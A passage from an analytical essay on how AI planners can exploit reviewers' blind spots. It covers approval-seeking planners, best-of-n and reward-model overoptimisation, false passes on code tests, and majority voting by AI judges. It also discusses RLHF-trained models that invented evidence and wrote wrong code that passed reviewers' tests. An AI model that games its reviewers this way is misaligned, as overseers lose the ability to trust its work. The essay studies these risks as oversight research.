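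A planner that wants only approval most closely resembles the actor in Turner's argument. If the reviewer gives scores and the planner wants the highest one, Goodhart's curse and Turner's argument both apply directly. If the reviewer only passes or fails plans, the planner has no reason to prefer a bad plan that passes to a good one that passes. It will submit whatever is most likely to pass. Suppose honest work passes 80% of the time. The planner will work honestly if its most effective trick passes 40% of the time, but not if that trick passes 95% of the time. Making good plans easier to approve can therefore reduce deception as well as delay.

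Eli writes that he almost built this motive into his planning assistant by having it rank plans on how likely the user was to approve them. He then realised that this would reward deceiving or manipulating the user, so he decided to rank plans on how much the user would like them instead. His list of unsolved problems still includes how to prevent the planner from finding blind spots in its model of the user.

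A planner that wants something other than approval treats approval as a constraint. The nearest unblocked strategy is mainly a problem with planners of this kind, including the factory team. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that a system is less likely to exploit its helper when it pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. That is reassuring when the helper only observes, but a planner that needs the reviewer's approval has a reason to care about the verdict whenever the reviewer would reject its favourite plans. If those plans are mostly sound, it has little to gain from predicting the reviewer's mistakes.

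How much it gains also depends on what a rejection costs. Suppose a bad factory plan would save $2.5 million, and the team can still get the sound plan approved if the reviewer rejects the bad one. If the bad plan has a 5% chance of passing, trying it first is worthwhile only if a rejection costs the team less than about $130,000. With a 40% chance, the limit rises to about $1.7 million. If rejections cost nothing, the team may as well try every bad plan it can think of, however small the chance of approval.

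A planner that *shares the reviewer's aims* would use its predictions in the opposite way. In the base example, the reviewer approves 720 good plans and 5 bad ones. If the planner recognises and withdraws four of the bad plans, only one of the remaining 721 is bad (0.14%). The planner could also point out what the reviewer had missed, which would help with later plans. Turner's argument about deliberately fooling a grader doesn't apply to this planner, but the optimizer's curse does, because the planner can also overrate plans, as both it and the reviewer did with the remaining bad one.

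An organisation may find it hard to tell whether its planner is optimising for approval or for good results. The two kinds of planner can behave identically while the reviewer catches most tricks. They start to behave differently once they learn to predict what the reviewer will miss, but by then the reviewer's approvals no longer reveal the difference.

### Diverse evaluators and shared blind spots

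Drexler relies on diverse, independent mechanisms for comparing and evaluating plans, while Turner advises against adding more graders. They disagree partly because they have different planners in mind. Drexler is describing generative models that return plans on request and have no stake in which one people choose. With such models, extra evaluators mostly catch unintentional mistakes. Turner is describing an actor that wants high grades and would try to fool a panel just as it would a single grader.

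Even with an honest planner, adding reviewers eventually stops helping if they share a blind spot. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of bad plans, as in the base example, but now 1% of bad plans have a flaw that all reviewers miss. Their other errors are independent, and each still passes 80% of good plans.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Share of bad plans that pass | Share of good plans that pass | Bad share of approvals |
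|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 0.69% |
| 2 | 1.16% | 64% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 51% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 41% | 0.27% |

The second reviewer helps a lot. The third and fourth catch almost no more bad plans but keep rejecting good ones, so the share of approved plans that are bad starts to rise. If all the reviewers' errors had been independent, three reviewers would have reduced that share to about 0.003%.

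A planner that is trying to get a false pass and has learned the shared flaw can get past all four reviewers as easily as past one. Diversity still makes its task harder, because fewer bad plans get past all four. In this example, one reviewer misses 50 of every 1,000 ways to make a plan bad, while the panel misses about 10. Drexler's case is therefore weaker the more chances the planner has had to learn what the panel lets through.

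Drexler's essay doesn't discuss blind spots that evaluators share, but different reviewers can easily have them. Four engineers with different specialities will all approve a bad foundation if they rely on the same mistaken soil survey. A second survey would probably help more than a fifth engineer. AI reviewers may have learned from much of the same data, and researchers can measure how much their errors coincide.

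Developers can also accidentally train a planner to exploit its reviewers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that exploitation is more likely when a helper's output directly provides the signal that trains the main system. If developers train a planner on the entire panel's verdicts, they reward it for any flaw that the whole panel misses, even if the original model was not aiming for approval. Keeping at least one reviewer's verdicts out of the training would leave a check that the planner had not been trained to pass, provided that this reviewer doesn't miss the same flaws as the others.

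## Experiments with automated reviewers

When the reviewer is a program or an AI model, researchers can easily test many of these arguments. They can have it judge thousands of plans and compare its verdicts with a more thorough reference, such as a larger set of tests or a group of mathematicians. The researchers count a plan as bad if it fails the reference. The reference can miss flaws too, so the true shares of bad plans may be higher than the measured ones.

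Some experiments vary only the number of attempts, the number of reviewers or the method of choosing among approved plans. The planner keeps generating the same kinds of plan, so any change in risk comes from selection. Other experiments use a more skilled planner or train the planner on the reviewer's verdicts, which changes the plans themselves.

### More attempts

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave language models short programming exercises from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. For each exercise, the models wrote programs until one passed the few tests that came with it. The researchers then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed. The models are old, but the design is still useful because it separates passing review from being correct.

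In one exercise, a model had to write a program that picks out the positive numbers in a list. Its program also turned decimals into whole numbers, so 2.5 would become 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed, and rerunning them would never reveal the error.

Taking the first program that passes is equivalent to choosing at random among the approved ones, so it doesn't favour false passes on any given exercise. More attempts still did harm when false passes were penalised. Stroebl and colleagues gave each model one point for a correct program, deducted zero to eight points for a false pass, and gave nothing if no program passed within the attempt limit. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they didn't penalise generating more programs.

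They explain this with a model that uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this simple model, 58% of exercises are easy and the rest are hard. The planner gets 87% of the easy ones right and 13% of the hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each row of this table assumes that the tests rejected all earlier attempts.

| Attempt | Chance that the exercise is easy | Chance of a correct program | Chance of a false pass | Highest cost at which the attempt is worthwhile |
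|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% | 0.62 |

The last column is the chance of a correct program divided by the chance of a false pass. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the planner should make two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the planner should make only one, and if it does six times as much, none. If the harm is less than about 0.6 times the good, another attempt is always worthwhile, because 0.6 is roughly the ratio of correct programs to false passes on hard exercises. The share of approved programs that are bad rises from 16% with one attempt to 28% with unlimited attempts, because the extra approvals come mostly from hard exercises.

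Extra attempts made false passes much more common for Llama 3.1 70B but increased them only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Where the increase was gradual and false passes were assumed to do little harm, the best number of attempts was much higher than five. The right limit also depends on how much harm a false pass does, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

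Much of the risk came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on harder problems from programming contests and found a similar pattern. The public tests passed no wrong programs for most problems, but passed many for a few. The average false-pass rate can therefore differ greatly from the rate on a particular task, and repairing the worst tests may help more than limiting attempts on every task.

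Rao and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-8B, attempt mathematics problems up to eight times each, and a program approved every attempt with the right final answer. An approved attempt was a false pass if its reasoning was unsound. As the reference, three mathematicians with doctorates checked 100 approved attempts from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an attempt came from. Two AI judges checked 1,000 approved attempts from each group.

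| Attempts needed to get both an approval and a rejection | Bad share of approvals: mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With samples of 100, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors and very probably real. Only one mathematician checked each attempt, so the study can't show how often the mathematicians would have disagreed.

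The increase is slower than the simplest theory predicts. If the false-pass rate were the same for every problem, Rao and colleagues' rough estimate implies that 28% at two attempts would rise to 56% at three and 100% at five. But the estimate treats a handful of attempts as an exact measure of difficulty, and bad attempts at hard problems may be easier to catch. Iyengar similarly reports that an AI reviewer of software repairs was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones.

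Both AI judges found the same upward trend, but they reported only about a quarter to a half as many false passes as the mathematicians did. An organisation that used such a judge to audit its reviewer would have concluded that the reviewer was much better than it was.

### Choosing by score

A planner that takes the first approved plan ignores any information in the reviewer's scores, and better plans are often available. When Llama 3 8B attempted a set of mathematics problems thousands of times, it answered 98% of them correctly at least once, but Iyengar reports that its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Picking the highest-scoring answer is one way to try to close such a gap.

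In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this effect changes as the number of answers grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. A language model wrote *n* answers to each prompt, a small reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the gold-standard model scored that answer. As *n* grew, the chosen answer's gold-standard score usually rose at first and later fell, while its score from the small model kept rising.

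They found that the gain in the gold-standard score follows the formula

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far picking the best of *n* shifts the answers away from what the language model usually writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *α* sets how quickly the gain grows at first, and *β* sets how quickly it falls away. Both depend on the reviewer.

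The damage grows very slowly because *d* does. The value of *d* is 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Suppose a reviewer's best results come from choosing among 100 answers. By the formula, choosing among 1,000 keeps 92% of the peak gain, and choosing among 60,000 keeps 56%. The whole gain would disappear at about five million answers, if the formula still held there. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. That is good evidence that the formula holds for these models, but Dorner and colleagues' theorem about small searches means that results from smaller searches cannot guarantee what a larger one will do.

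Larger reward models and more training data both allowed higher peaks. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline.

Their experiment tracks average quality, which can fall without the share of bad plans rising much. It also counts anything the gold-standard model rates highly as good, even if people would dislike it. Since the small models learned from the gold-standard model, they may have picked up some of its errors, which would not appear in the results.

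More recent results are mixed. Iyengar examined a score that combines many AI judges and reward models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 answers to choose from, compared with about 81% for a random choice among answers that the AI judges had approved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a random answer approved by a single judge.

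Iyengar found that, for repairs to real software, choosing the highest-scoring repair beat every pass mark tested when there were at least two to choose from. With 16 repairs, it beat the best pass mark by 4.4 percentage points. These searches were small, though, and a forecast of the success rate from a few repairs depended heavily on the top of the score range. Assuming normal tails there changed the forecast for 16 repairs from about 5 points too high to about 7 points too low.

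A reviewer can also fail by providing too little information to choose well. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. But choosing the highest-scored answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. It found the best answer 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

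Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones. The judge's scores reflected this difference, but that doesn't help the planner choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When answers tied for first place, the planner had to pick among them at random.

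Comparing two answers directly worked much better than scoring them separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparisons captured 61% of the possible improvement, while separate scores captured 21%. When separate scores tied but the reference rated one answer higher, direct comparison usually picked a winner and was right about 78% of the time. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made both methods look better. The advantage of direct comparison was less reliable when choosing among four answers on a limited budget.

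Landesberg's result shows that an organisation should test its reviewer on the choice it will make. If a reviewer can separate good projects from bad ones but can't rank competing designs for the same project, its scores will do little to improve that choice. The result doesn't show the optimizer's curse overwhelming a reviewer, because the judge's choices were still better than random, and choosing among four answers leaves little room for extreme errors.

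*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests whether AI judges notice specific flaws. The researchers took records of AI systems doing research, planted a single flaw in each, and asked judges to score the original and altered versions separately. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The best judge succeeded on 46% of flaws in reasoning, 55% of flaws in tool use and 48% of flaws in final reports. Some judges succeeded on almost none. Ties counted as failures, and many judges probably gave both versions the same score, so a low figure doesn't mean that a judge preferred the flawed version. But a tie still gives a planner no reason to avoid the flawed plan.

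These experiments all rank plans by the reviewer's score rather than by a criterion of the planner's own, such as cost, so they don't directly test the factory example, where skipping the foundations made a plan cheaper. Stroebl and colleagues did find that programs that passed by mistake tended to be less readable than correct ones, in that they followed instructions about names, comments and line lengths less often. A planner that ranked approved programs by readability would therefore probably choose fewer false passes than one that chose at random. Ranking them by some other quality might have the opposite effect, but the study did not test this.

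### More reviewers

A majority vote can let through more bad plans than a single reviewer would, which can't happen when every reviewer must approve. If most reviewers make the same mistake about a bad plan, it is more likely to pass a vote than a review by one of them chosen at random.

Iyengar works out exactly when this makes the approved plans riskier. Let *F*₁ be the share of bad plans that pass one random reviewer, and *F*ₖ the share that pass a majority of *k* reviewers, where *k* is odd. Let *T*₁ and *T*ₖ be the same shares for good plans. The vote raises the bad share of approvals if and only if

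*F*ₖ ÷ *F*₁ > *T*ₖ ÷ *T*₁.

Voting can raise the pass rates of both good and bad plans. The odds that an approved plan is bad depend on the ratio of these rates, so voting raises those odds only if it raises the bad plans' pass rate by the larger factor.

One of Iyengar's examples has 40% good answers and 60% bad ones. Of the bad answers, 60% are convincing and fool a given judge three times in four, while the other 40% fool a judge one time in twenty. A single judge therefore passes 47% of bad answers. A very large panel passes 60%, because the majority almost always approves the convincing ones and rejects the others. If 90% of good answers convince every judge and the other 10% convince none, voting leaves the good answers' pass rate at 90%, and the bad share of approvals rises from 44% with a single judge to 50% with the panel.

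Suppose instead that every good answer convinces each judge 60% of the time. A large panel then passes nearly 100% of good answers, up from 60% with a single judge. The bad share of approvals falls from 54% to 47%, even though the panel still passes more bad answers than a single judge would. The increase in bad plans approved therefore isn't enough to tell whether a vote makes the approved plans riskier.

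Iyengar tested the condition on the verdicts of eight AI judges. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third fooled at least six of the eight. On average, a judge passed about 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently, only about 15% would have fooled six or more, so their mistakes overlapped substantially.

To compare one vote with nine, Iyengar drew a random judge for each vote. Nine votes raised the pass rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The first increase is proportionally larger (5.2% against 2.6%), so the condition holds. But the effect is tiny. If half of all answers were wrong, the share of approved answers that are wrong would rise from 35.3% to 35.9%. Voting made the approved answers riskier on 61% of problems, but the average over all problems hardly changed.

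Voting helped on GPQA, where nine votes reduced the pass rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. The average share of approved answers that were wrong fell from 43% to 36%, and with 64 answers to choose from, the chance of submitting a correct one rose by 4.8 percentage points. The same judges reviewed both sets of questions, but their agreement about the wrong answers differed between the sets, so an organisation can't tell from a panel's members alone whether it will help.

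Extra votes also use resources that could go towards more plans. Iyengar counted a judge's vote and a new answer equally against the budget. Compared with the best use of the same budget, always using nine votes scored 1.7 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.8 points lower on GPQA, while always using one vote scored 0.1 and 2.6 points lower. On MATH-500, then, most of the loss from using nine votes came from spending the budget on votes instead of new answers.

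### More skilled planners

Stroebl and colleagues report that programs that pass the tests are more likely to be wrong if they come from a weaker model. Iyengar reused the same programs and found that wrong programs are more likely to pass if they come from a stronger model. On HumanEval exercises, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong answers passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Ranking 17 models by skill gave almost the same order as ranking them by this rate. Iyengar calls the result a replication, but the two studies measure different rates, which move in opposite directions as skill increases.

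Both findings can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. The table applies Iyengar's false-pass rates to 1,000 programs from each model. The numbers of correct programs are made up for illustration, and every correct program passes the tests.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Stronger model on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 | 900 |
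| False-pass rate | 1.5% | 31% | 31% |
| False passes | about 14 | 31 | 279 |
| Bad share of approvals | 12% | 3.3% | 74% |

The stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler. Its programs may mishandle an unusual input, while the weaker model's often don't work at all. A wrong program from the stronger model is about 20 times as likely to pass review as one from the weaker model, but the stronger model writes so few wrong programs that its approved programs are still more likely to be correct.

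The last column shows why this may not continue. Organisations tend to give better planners harder work. If the stronger model gets only a tenth of that work right and its mistakes stay just as hard to spot, most of what passes is bad. The 74% figure is only an illustration, because the false-pass rate could be lower on harder tasks, as it seems to be for the reviewer of software repairs.

The false-pass rate matters more than the bad share of approvals when the concern is a planner that deliberately submits bad plans, because such a planner wouldn't mix in good ones. None of these models was deliberately trying to get bad work past the tests, so GPT-4o's 31% doesn't show how often it would succeed if it tried.

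Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The weaker models' programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's programs overall, including those that would fail the tests.

When a reviewer gives scores, adjusting the pass mark may undo part of a more skilled model's advantage in getting wrong answers approved. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger version's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger version's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The larger version's answers had scored higher whether they were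 right or wrong. A fixed set of tests has no pass mark to adjust, so an organisation that relies on tests would have to write new ones.

Gao and colleagues also expected a larger language model to exploit reviewer errors faster, but they found almost no difference. When they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gap between the reviewer's score and the gold-standard score stayed about the same, and gold-standard scores peaked at nearly the same value of *d*. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. This is weak evidence about planners that can predict what a reviewer will miss, because the experiment compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and neither model had any information about its reviewer.

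Using several planners also changes the pool of plans, but models tend to struggle with the same problems. On one set of mathematics problems, the per-problem success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their answers raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. On problems that neither planner can solve, adding the second mostly gives the reviewer more wrong answers to catch.

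### Training on the reviewer's verdicts

A planner can also learn from its reviewer. Gao and colleagues compared picking the highest-scored answer with reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Gold-standard scores again rose and then fell. For a given score from the small reward model, the two methods produced fairly similar gold-standard scores, although reinforcement learning did worse than selection at first and reached a higher peak.

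So in this experiment, training against a reviewer was not clearly worse than selecting against it to the same extent. But training can go much further. The square of *d* grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, so raising it to 20 by selection alone would take more than a billion answers. In training, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues warn that equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimisation, since training had to move further to achieve the same improvement. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It limited the decline but didn't produce better answers at a given distance.

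Rao and colleagues instead trained a model to prefer approved attempts at mathematics problems over rejected ones. To test how reviewer errors affect this training, they replaced the correct answer with 0 in the answer key for 20% of the problems. On those problems, the program that checked the answers then approved attempts whose final answer was 0.

The model produced an answer matching the corrupted key 4.3% of the time with 2 attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If each attempt has the same independent chance of a match, 4.3% for 2 attempts implies about 30% for 16. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain the increase, without the model learning anything about the error.

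The effect on training is less clear. Rao and colleagues argue that false passes from large searches gradually make the model worse, and with 16 attempts and a corrupted key, accuracy did fall from 20.8% in the third round to 19.1% in the fourth. But with 2 attempts it fell from 20.0% in the first round to 12.7% in the fourth, even though the model had matched the corrupted key far less often. They attribute the larger drop to a shortage of training examples, since the smaller search produced only about a quarter as many.

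With a correct answer key, Llama 3.1 8B reached 21.7% accuracy after training with 2 attempts per problem and 20.7% after training with 16. Two newer models showed the opposite pattern or almost no difference. When Rao and colleagues gave every version the same 5,000 training examples, accuracy was 21.3% with 2 attempts and 21.4% with 16. More attempts clearly produced more false passes, but there is little sign in these results that training on those passes made the model worse.

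After two failed attempts, their own method gives the model one of those attempts and the correct answer, and the model writes a new solution. A model given the answer can invent reasoning to fit it, so the method removes the final answer and checks whether the model reaches it again from the reasoning alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached 22.2%, or 21.0% without the check. With the corrupted answer key, it matched the false answers only 4.9% of the time and ended at 20.4%, higher than either of the other versions. Because the model judges its own reasoning, the check can still pass a mistake that the model makes consistently.

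## Experiments with human reviewers

Human reviewers can notice a flaw they weren't looking for, which a fixed set of tests can't do. They also get tired, run out of time and give credit for good writing. Somebody can optimise work for their approval in three ways:

- *Selection*: the planner produces many finished plans and carries out one that the reviewer happens to pass.
- *Training*: developers adjust the planner itself so that it produces work that reviewers approve.
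- *Presentation*: the planner keeps the same plan but argues for it more convincingly.

These overlap, since training can teach a planner to present its work better. Most of the direct evidence from human reviewers concerns training.

### Reviewing answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings are used to train a reward model, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues had people judge the work of small language models before and after RLHF.

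In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The reviewers were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and they had only three minutes. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

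Each task had a more thorough reference. For the passages, it was the answer that three to five people chose with no time limit. For the programs, it was a set of tests (34 on average), and a correct program had to pass them all.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a general reward model, built from the preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. The other used a task-specific reward model, built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reviewers' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed those two tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

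| | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | False-pass rate | Estimated bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% | 40% → 48% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% | 41% → 56% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% | 46% → 59% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the work hardly improved. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and the reviewers' error rate by 7.4, while accuracy fell by 1.8, from about 52% to about 50%. The rise in false passes (wrong answers that were approved) can be calculated from these figures. Approval minus accuracy equals the share of answers that were false passes minus the share that were right but rejected, and the error rate is the sum of the same two shares. False passes as a share of all answers therefore rose by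 half of 9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4, or 9.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in approval.

The estimates in the last column are based on three assumptions: initial accuracy was 52% for questions and 35% for programs, the initial false-pass rate applies to all wrong answers, and training left accuracy unchanged in the second and third rows. Wen and colleagues measured the initial false-pass rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. The estimates could be off by several points.

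By these estimates, review helped little after training. With the general reward model, reviewers approved about 56% of answers before training and 65% after. Before training, picking from the approved answers instead of all answers lowered the chance of getting a wrong one from 48% to 40%, but after training it lowered the chance only from 50% to 48%. With the task-specific reward model, the reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

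Carelessness doesn't explain the extra errors, because reviewers used the full three minutes on questions for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The increase was also widespread. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of reviewers made more errors after the model was trained.

### What the models learned

In the question-answering task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing, while the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model was also less likely to contradict itself halfway through an argument. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason to agree.

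The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the reviewers thought of. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full reference tests but failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model's program passed 27% of the reference tests but all of the reviewer's. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so reviewers found it harder to follow and relied more on their tests.

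As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for approval. Accuracy rose, and the false-pass rate increased much less than it did with the stand-in. Reviewers became more confident and better calibrated when judging programs, but they were often unsure about answers to questions because the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well. The damage therefore seems to come from training on a flawed signal rather than from training itself.

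### A disputed result

The question-answering results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut passages off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When the critics reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

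They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run, they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model. The model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

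Chandna and colleagues include a reply from the original authors, who say that many companies shorten their training inputs and that they withheld the passage on purpose because real reviewers have no time to check long documents. This is true of some reviewers, but withholding the passage means the study is evidence about training with an uninformed reviewer, not about RLHF in general. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by being more convincing, while one that can find it may do better by being right.

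The programming result is less doubtful. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the experiment. Their improved model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody measured how many of those wrong answers people would approve.

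### Plans that nobody optimised

People approve many bad plans even without any optimisation. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) showed 248 people an AI assistant's plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% of people trusted the good plans to give a correct outcome, and the same percentage trusted the flawed ones. Since half the plans were flawed, about half of the trusted plans were too.

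Some of the flaws were minor, and the assistant often completed the credit card payment correctly despite an imperfect plan. But another plan combined two currency transactions into one step, which made the assistant miss one of them every time, and 80% to 89% of people trusted that plan. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan but made all three good plans worse on average.

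People do better when they can check each step. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and people judged 76% of them correctly. These plans list every move, so a patient reader can follow them to the end and see whether the balls arrive, but few business plans can be checked this way.

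Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. If 10% of the judgements were wrong before such a review, about 6.5% of those that passed would still be wrong.

### Giving reviewers help

An obvious remedy is to have another AI system point out problems. When Chen and colleagues added explanations to the robot plans, people judged 88% of the plans correctly, compared with 76% without them. But the researchers had made sure that the explanations were accurate, and each one stated whether the plan worked. A real critic may be wrong, so the 88% is closer to an upper limit on what explanations can do. Letting people ask for a revised plan didn't help. They judged 69% correctly, and the difference from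 76% could easily be due to chance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two less encouraging experiments, in which reviewers knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. The forms of help it tested had no overall advantage, although showing people arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the system was wrong, which is when a reviewer matters most. In the second experiment, people did their own research online and became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. The paper also reanalyses an earlier, more optimistic study and concludes that its reviewers probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

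A reviewer who spots a problem may not act on it. The *EduPanel* experts agreed less with planted errors than with correct judgements, but they rarely revised their own ratings in either case (21% and 17% of the time, respectively).

### Selection and presentation

None of these experiments varied the number of candidates, so they don't test selection on people. But the false-pass rates that Wen and colleagues measured give some idea of how strong its effect could be. Suppose the untrained model gives two wrong answers to a question, and a planner submits both and uses either one that passes. If each has a 46.7% chance of passing and the reviewers' verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.467)², or 72%. A single wrong answer from the model trained with the general reward model passed 70% of the time. In the task-specific setting, the same calculation gives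 65%, which is also the rate for a single wrong answer after training. For programming, the figures are 50% and 48%.

So for a planner that submits only bad work, a second attempt could have helped about as much as the training did. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a reviewer who misunderstands a question may misjudge both answers in the same way. Researchers could settle this cheaply by showing reviewers one, four or sixteen candidates for each task and recording how often the planner gets a false pass.

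The evidence on presentation is mostly indirect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI systems shifted people's opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than conversations with elite competitive debaters did.

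Much of this advantage came from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made an AI system write replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A planner might gain a similar advantage by giving its reviewer a large amount of supporting material, and a strict page limit might reduce that advantage.

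But changing someone's opinion is different from getting a bad plan approved. The policy questions had no agreed right answers, and nobody asked the participants to look for errors. An AI system that argued for a good plan would be just as persuasive, which could make review more accurate. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers would have to give reviewers the same flawed plan with a plain description and with a persuasive one.

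### From short tasks to open-ended plans

A team reviewing a factory design has weeks instead of minutes, and it can call in specialists, question the planner and demand more evidence. This should lower the false-pass rate, so the rates in these experiments are poor estimates for careful professional review. They may be more realistic for someone who approves dozens of actions by an AI assistant every day.

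The share of bad work also differs, since about half of the answers to the passage questions were wrong, while most plans that reach a professional reviewer are probably sound. If only 10% of plans were bad and reviewers passed good and bad ones at the rates estimated for the general reward model, the bad share of approvals would be 7.4% before training and 9.5% after. The absolute risk is much lower than in the experiment, but training again removes most of the benefit of review.

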